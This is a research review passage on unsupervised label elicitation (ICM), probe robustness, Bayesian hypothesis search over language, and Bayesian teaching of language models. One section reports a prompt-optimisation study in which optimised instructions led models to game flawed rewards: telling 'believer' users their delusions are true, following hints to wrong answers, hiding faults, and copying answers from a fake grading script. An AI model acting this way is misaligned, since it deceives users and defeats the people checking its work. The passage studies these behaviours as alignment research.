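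| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

For helpful replies, ICM scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary human labels. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. With those annotators as teachers in a weak-to-strong experiment, a student that reached 79.7% would have recovered 96% of the performance gap.

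Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment using a file with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code on another model. They also trained a reward model on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A production-grade reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

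### Where ICM gets its direction

Unlike a probe, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing what "true" means. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. It is consistent to call both honest options more harmless, or both dishonest ones. The model favours the honest options because of what it learned about harm from text.

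The scoring rule preserves little of this preference. Suppose a Bayesian thinks "True" is 99 times as likely to have its ordinary meaning as to have been swapped with "False". In a large set of swapped labels, each label is easy to predict from the others, which show that the meanings are reversed, so the swapped set scores almost as well as the correct one. Scoring by the joint probability of all the labels would keep the odds at 99:1, because the first few swapped labels would be surprising.

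*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls this joint probability "coherence", in a theory meant to cover ICM and several related methods. The paper treats the pretrained model as a prior and argues that it is the best one available in practice because it comes from the largest available sample of data. It classes the search as unsupervised but the whole pipeline as semi-supervised.

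ICM's search probably makes up for some of what the score loses. Early on, the model sees few labels and must rely on its own concept of truth. Wen and colleagues tested this by starting the search with labels that were all wrong, and accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately. If each wrong label had been 9:1 evidence for swapped meanings, eight of them would have outweighed prior odds of 99:1 for the ordinary meaning by more than 400,000 to one. The model's prior odds must have been much higher, or it must have learned much less from the wrong examples.

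Correct labels may still have influenced the experiment slightly. Wen and colleagues adjusted α by watching the speed of the search, not by consulting validation data. But they recommend eight starting labels because starting with none gave nearly random results and starting with all of them often went badly. They presumably needed correct answers to discover this. They also couldn't check whether the benchmarks were in Llama's pretraining data, though they say the data for the Claude assistant were certainly not in that model's training text.

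ICM can't find a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues made up a reader who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. People with such a preference would have to state it in an instruction or show it through labels.

### When something stands out more than truth

The sun poems were an extreme case, and standard benchmarks are easy in ways that real problems may not be. Canavan and colleagues therefore built harder datasets. They tested CCS and other probes, along with methods that train on easy labelled questions and are meant to generalize to hard ones. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs much less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own previous labels. This method had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They didn't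 test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

Researchers took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. Adding a character who agreed with the solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

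They also used political statements with two sets of labels, one for whether the statement was accurate and one for which side it favoured. The prompt was supposed to determine which set the answers matched. When it asked about politics, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked about accuracy, the same was true of nearly every method, and the only exceptions were some that combined many probes.

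Another test used sequences of computer commands, a few of them malicious. The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements comparing the sizes of numbers scored 0.87 with a large Llama model, but only 0.67 with a small one.

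Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the opinions. All the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, even though some distinguished right from wrong solutions well.

Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose the direction of the unsupervised probes, and took activity from the layer where CCS had worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. The probes failed even with this help, which they wouldn't have in real use. The researchers also tried combining probes with each other, and unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples, but neither helped reliably. They worry most about silent failure. For example, if someone uses such a method to detect lawbreaking that people can't recognise, nothing will show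 that it has been detecting something else.

### Rules in plain language

In all these methods, the prior is implicit in the pretrained model, and nobody can read it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) comes closer to Christiano's idea of a human prior over readable hypotheses. Its hypotheses are short English descriptions, such as "powers of two". Given some examples, a language model proposes up to about a hundred descriptions, and the program weights each by a prior and a likelihood. It then predicts new cases by averaging over all the descriptions rather than relying on the best one.

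One of the tasks is the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. To calculate the likelihood, a language model translates each description into a short program that lists the numbers it covers. Each example then has a probability of one divided by the length of the list, apart from a small allowance for errors. For the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" covers seven numbers and "even numbers" covers 50, so the likelihood ratio is (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600:1 in favour of powers of two. But the description "2, 8, 16 and 64" covers only four numbers and beats powers of two by about 9:1, so only a prior can explain why people expect 32 to belong.

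Ellis fitted that prior to people's judgements. A pretrained network converts each description into 384 numbers, and the prior gives each number an adjustable weight. The program then adjusts the weights so as to maximise

Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

where r is the share of people who say that a new case belongs, and p is the model's probability that it does. People never have to say how plausible a description is, as they would in Christiano's procedure. The program works back from their judgements of cases to a prior over descriptions. This is much less work for them, but two priors that lead to the same judgements would be indistinguishable.

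A harder task used 112 concepts about coloured shapes. Over many batches, 1,596 people had picked out the shapes they thought belonged to a concept and then seen the correct answers. Ellis's model explained 81% of the variation in their responses and came within 3% of their accuracy. GPT-4 without the Bayesian calculation did worse on both measures. Ellis's model needed a fitted prior on this task because an ordinary language model's probabilities depended too much on how a description was worded.

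The prior also worked for two new concepts. It predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" quickly, and they did. For "shapes with the least common colour", it predicted that people would need four batches, and they needed three.

In the shapes task, the evidence came from correct labels and the prior came from human judgements of other concepts. Because Ellis fitted the prior to people's judgements, the model also made some of their mistakes. When the correct rule was to pick the largest shape only if it was blue, both people and the model apparently learned to pick the largest blue shape. Fitting the prior to the correct answers instead made the model slightly more accurate than people, but worse at predicting their judgements. Demski's objection that a prior learned from people contains their errors applies here, though the errors were small.

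Christiano's texts would be far longer than these descriptions, and Ellis doubts whether the approach can scale to complex systems of rules. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, extended the approach to evidence that arrives over time. They replaced the fitted prior with a general preference for short descriptions. Their program keeps a limited set of candidate rules and uses a language model to revise them after each example. On 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers, the program's accuracy with five proposals was closer to people's than that of a specialised search with up to 500,000.

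The program also reproduced the errors people make because of the order in which they see evidence. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and keep that answer even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact Bayesian would reach the same conclusion in either order. The effect was stronger in people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time, and the program matched this when the researchers reduced its candidates from 70 to 20. These results support a theory of human thinking, but they also suggest that a search for a background text may discard the right candidate before the evidence for it arrives if the search keeps too few.

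### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

Caleb Biddulph's post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a search for longer texts. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, the trick is stored in the weights, where people can't read it. Biddulph and colleagues instead changed only the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each task. They used an existing method called GEPA, in which one language model attempts many tasks and a second reads the attempts and their rewards, then writes better instructions. GEPA repeats this and keeps the instructions that earn the most reward.

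The researchers tried it in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI advice, but not those of sceptical users. In the third, a model had to criticise its own word puzzles and could earn a higher reward by hiding their faults.

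Most of the instructions that led to frequent cheating described it openly. In the setting with delusions, one set of instructions told the model to work out whether the user was a "skeptic" or a "believer", and to tell believers their suspicions were true. Models trained by reinforcement learning to cheat at similar rates mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model deleted the objectionable instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real task improved.

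A commenter under the post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation, the later name for Christiano's procedure, and knew of no other experiments on it. In both, a program searches for a text that people can read. Christiano wanted people's judgement of plausibility to count during the search. But GEPA's search uses only the reward, which the researchers had deliberately made flawed, so it was steered in the wrong direction. The text was judged only afterwards, when parts of it were deleted. The researchers could confirm that deletion helped because they knew the correct reward.

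Deleting the obvious passage did not always fix the model's behaviour. After one deletion, the remaining instructions told the model to use jargon like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and it kept validating delusions. In the setting with hints, telling the model that it was a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script made it copy answers from a fake script. A person might see nothing wrong with that sentence. Christiano's procedure trains networks to apply the text as people would, but prompt optimisation does nothing to ensure that the model applies it that way.

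Optimised instructions also earned less reward than reinforcement learning in two of the three settings, a problem Christiano had expected with texts. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. If a model cheats without being told to, the search isn't rewarded for describing the cheating in the instructions. This happened with an early version of the word puzzles.

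### Practising Bayes' rule

Examples of good updating can also teach a language model how to update its beliefs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The 624 possible users differ in their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price. An exact Bayesian model that starts by treating all users as equally likely picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

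Most language models hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other from the exact Bayesian's conversations with users, including its wrong guesses.

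| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian model's guesses taught better than correct answers did, although training on correct answers should in principle teach a network to follow Bayes' rule given enough simulated cases, as with the networks behind TabPFN. Two users may choose different flights from the same list, and the early rounds give too little evidence to identify the user. The correct answers therefore look partly random, while the Bayesian model always makes the same guess from the same evidence. With only ten conversations for each user, this consistency probably helped. Qiu and colleagues had expected the guesses to teach the models to stay uncertain.

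The skill carried over to variations on the flight task, to hotel recommendations, and to shopping for real products, where an exact Bayesian model would be difficult to write down. This is the most interesting result because it suggests that a model can learn to update on a task where the right update is known and use that skill elsewhere. It doesn't show that a model can learn without correct labels, because the user revealed the right flight after every round. The researchers had also designed the users, so the Bayesian teacher knew exactly how their choices depended on their preferences.

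In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the trained models really hold beliefs of this kind, focusing on Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Its mistakes also followed the exact Bayesian's ranking more closely. When it was wrong, it gave the exact Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

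The researchers also trained probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, this time using the exact Bayesian's beliefs as labels. The probes' readings matched those labels more closely in the model trained on Bayesian guesses. By altering that model's activity, the researchers could give it a particular prior about the user and partly change its recommendations. When they transferred its beliefs to the other model, the other model's recommendations became more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the model trained on Bayesian guesses. Training on these guesses had apparently improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

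A good teacher matters, and a language model may be a poor one. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained students on games in which a player asks questions to identify something hidden, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the comparison teacher. The model succeeded only 0.2% of the time in a game about a hidden circuit, and in a game about films it opened with the same pair of films 38% of the time. Its students still had the lowest prediction error, because a repetitive teacher is easy to imitate.
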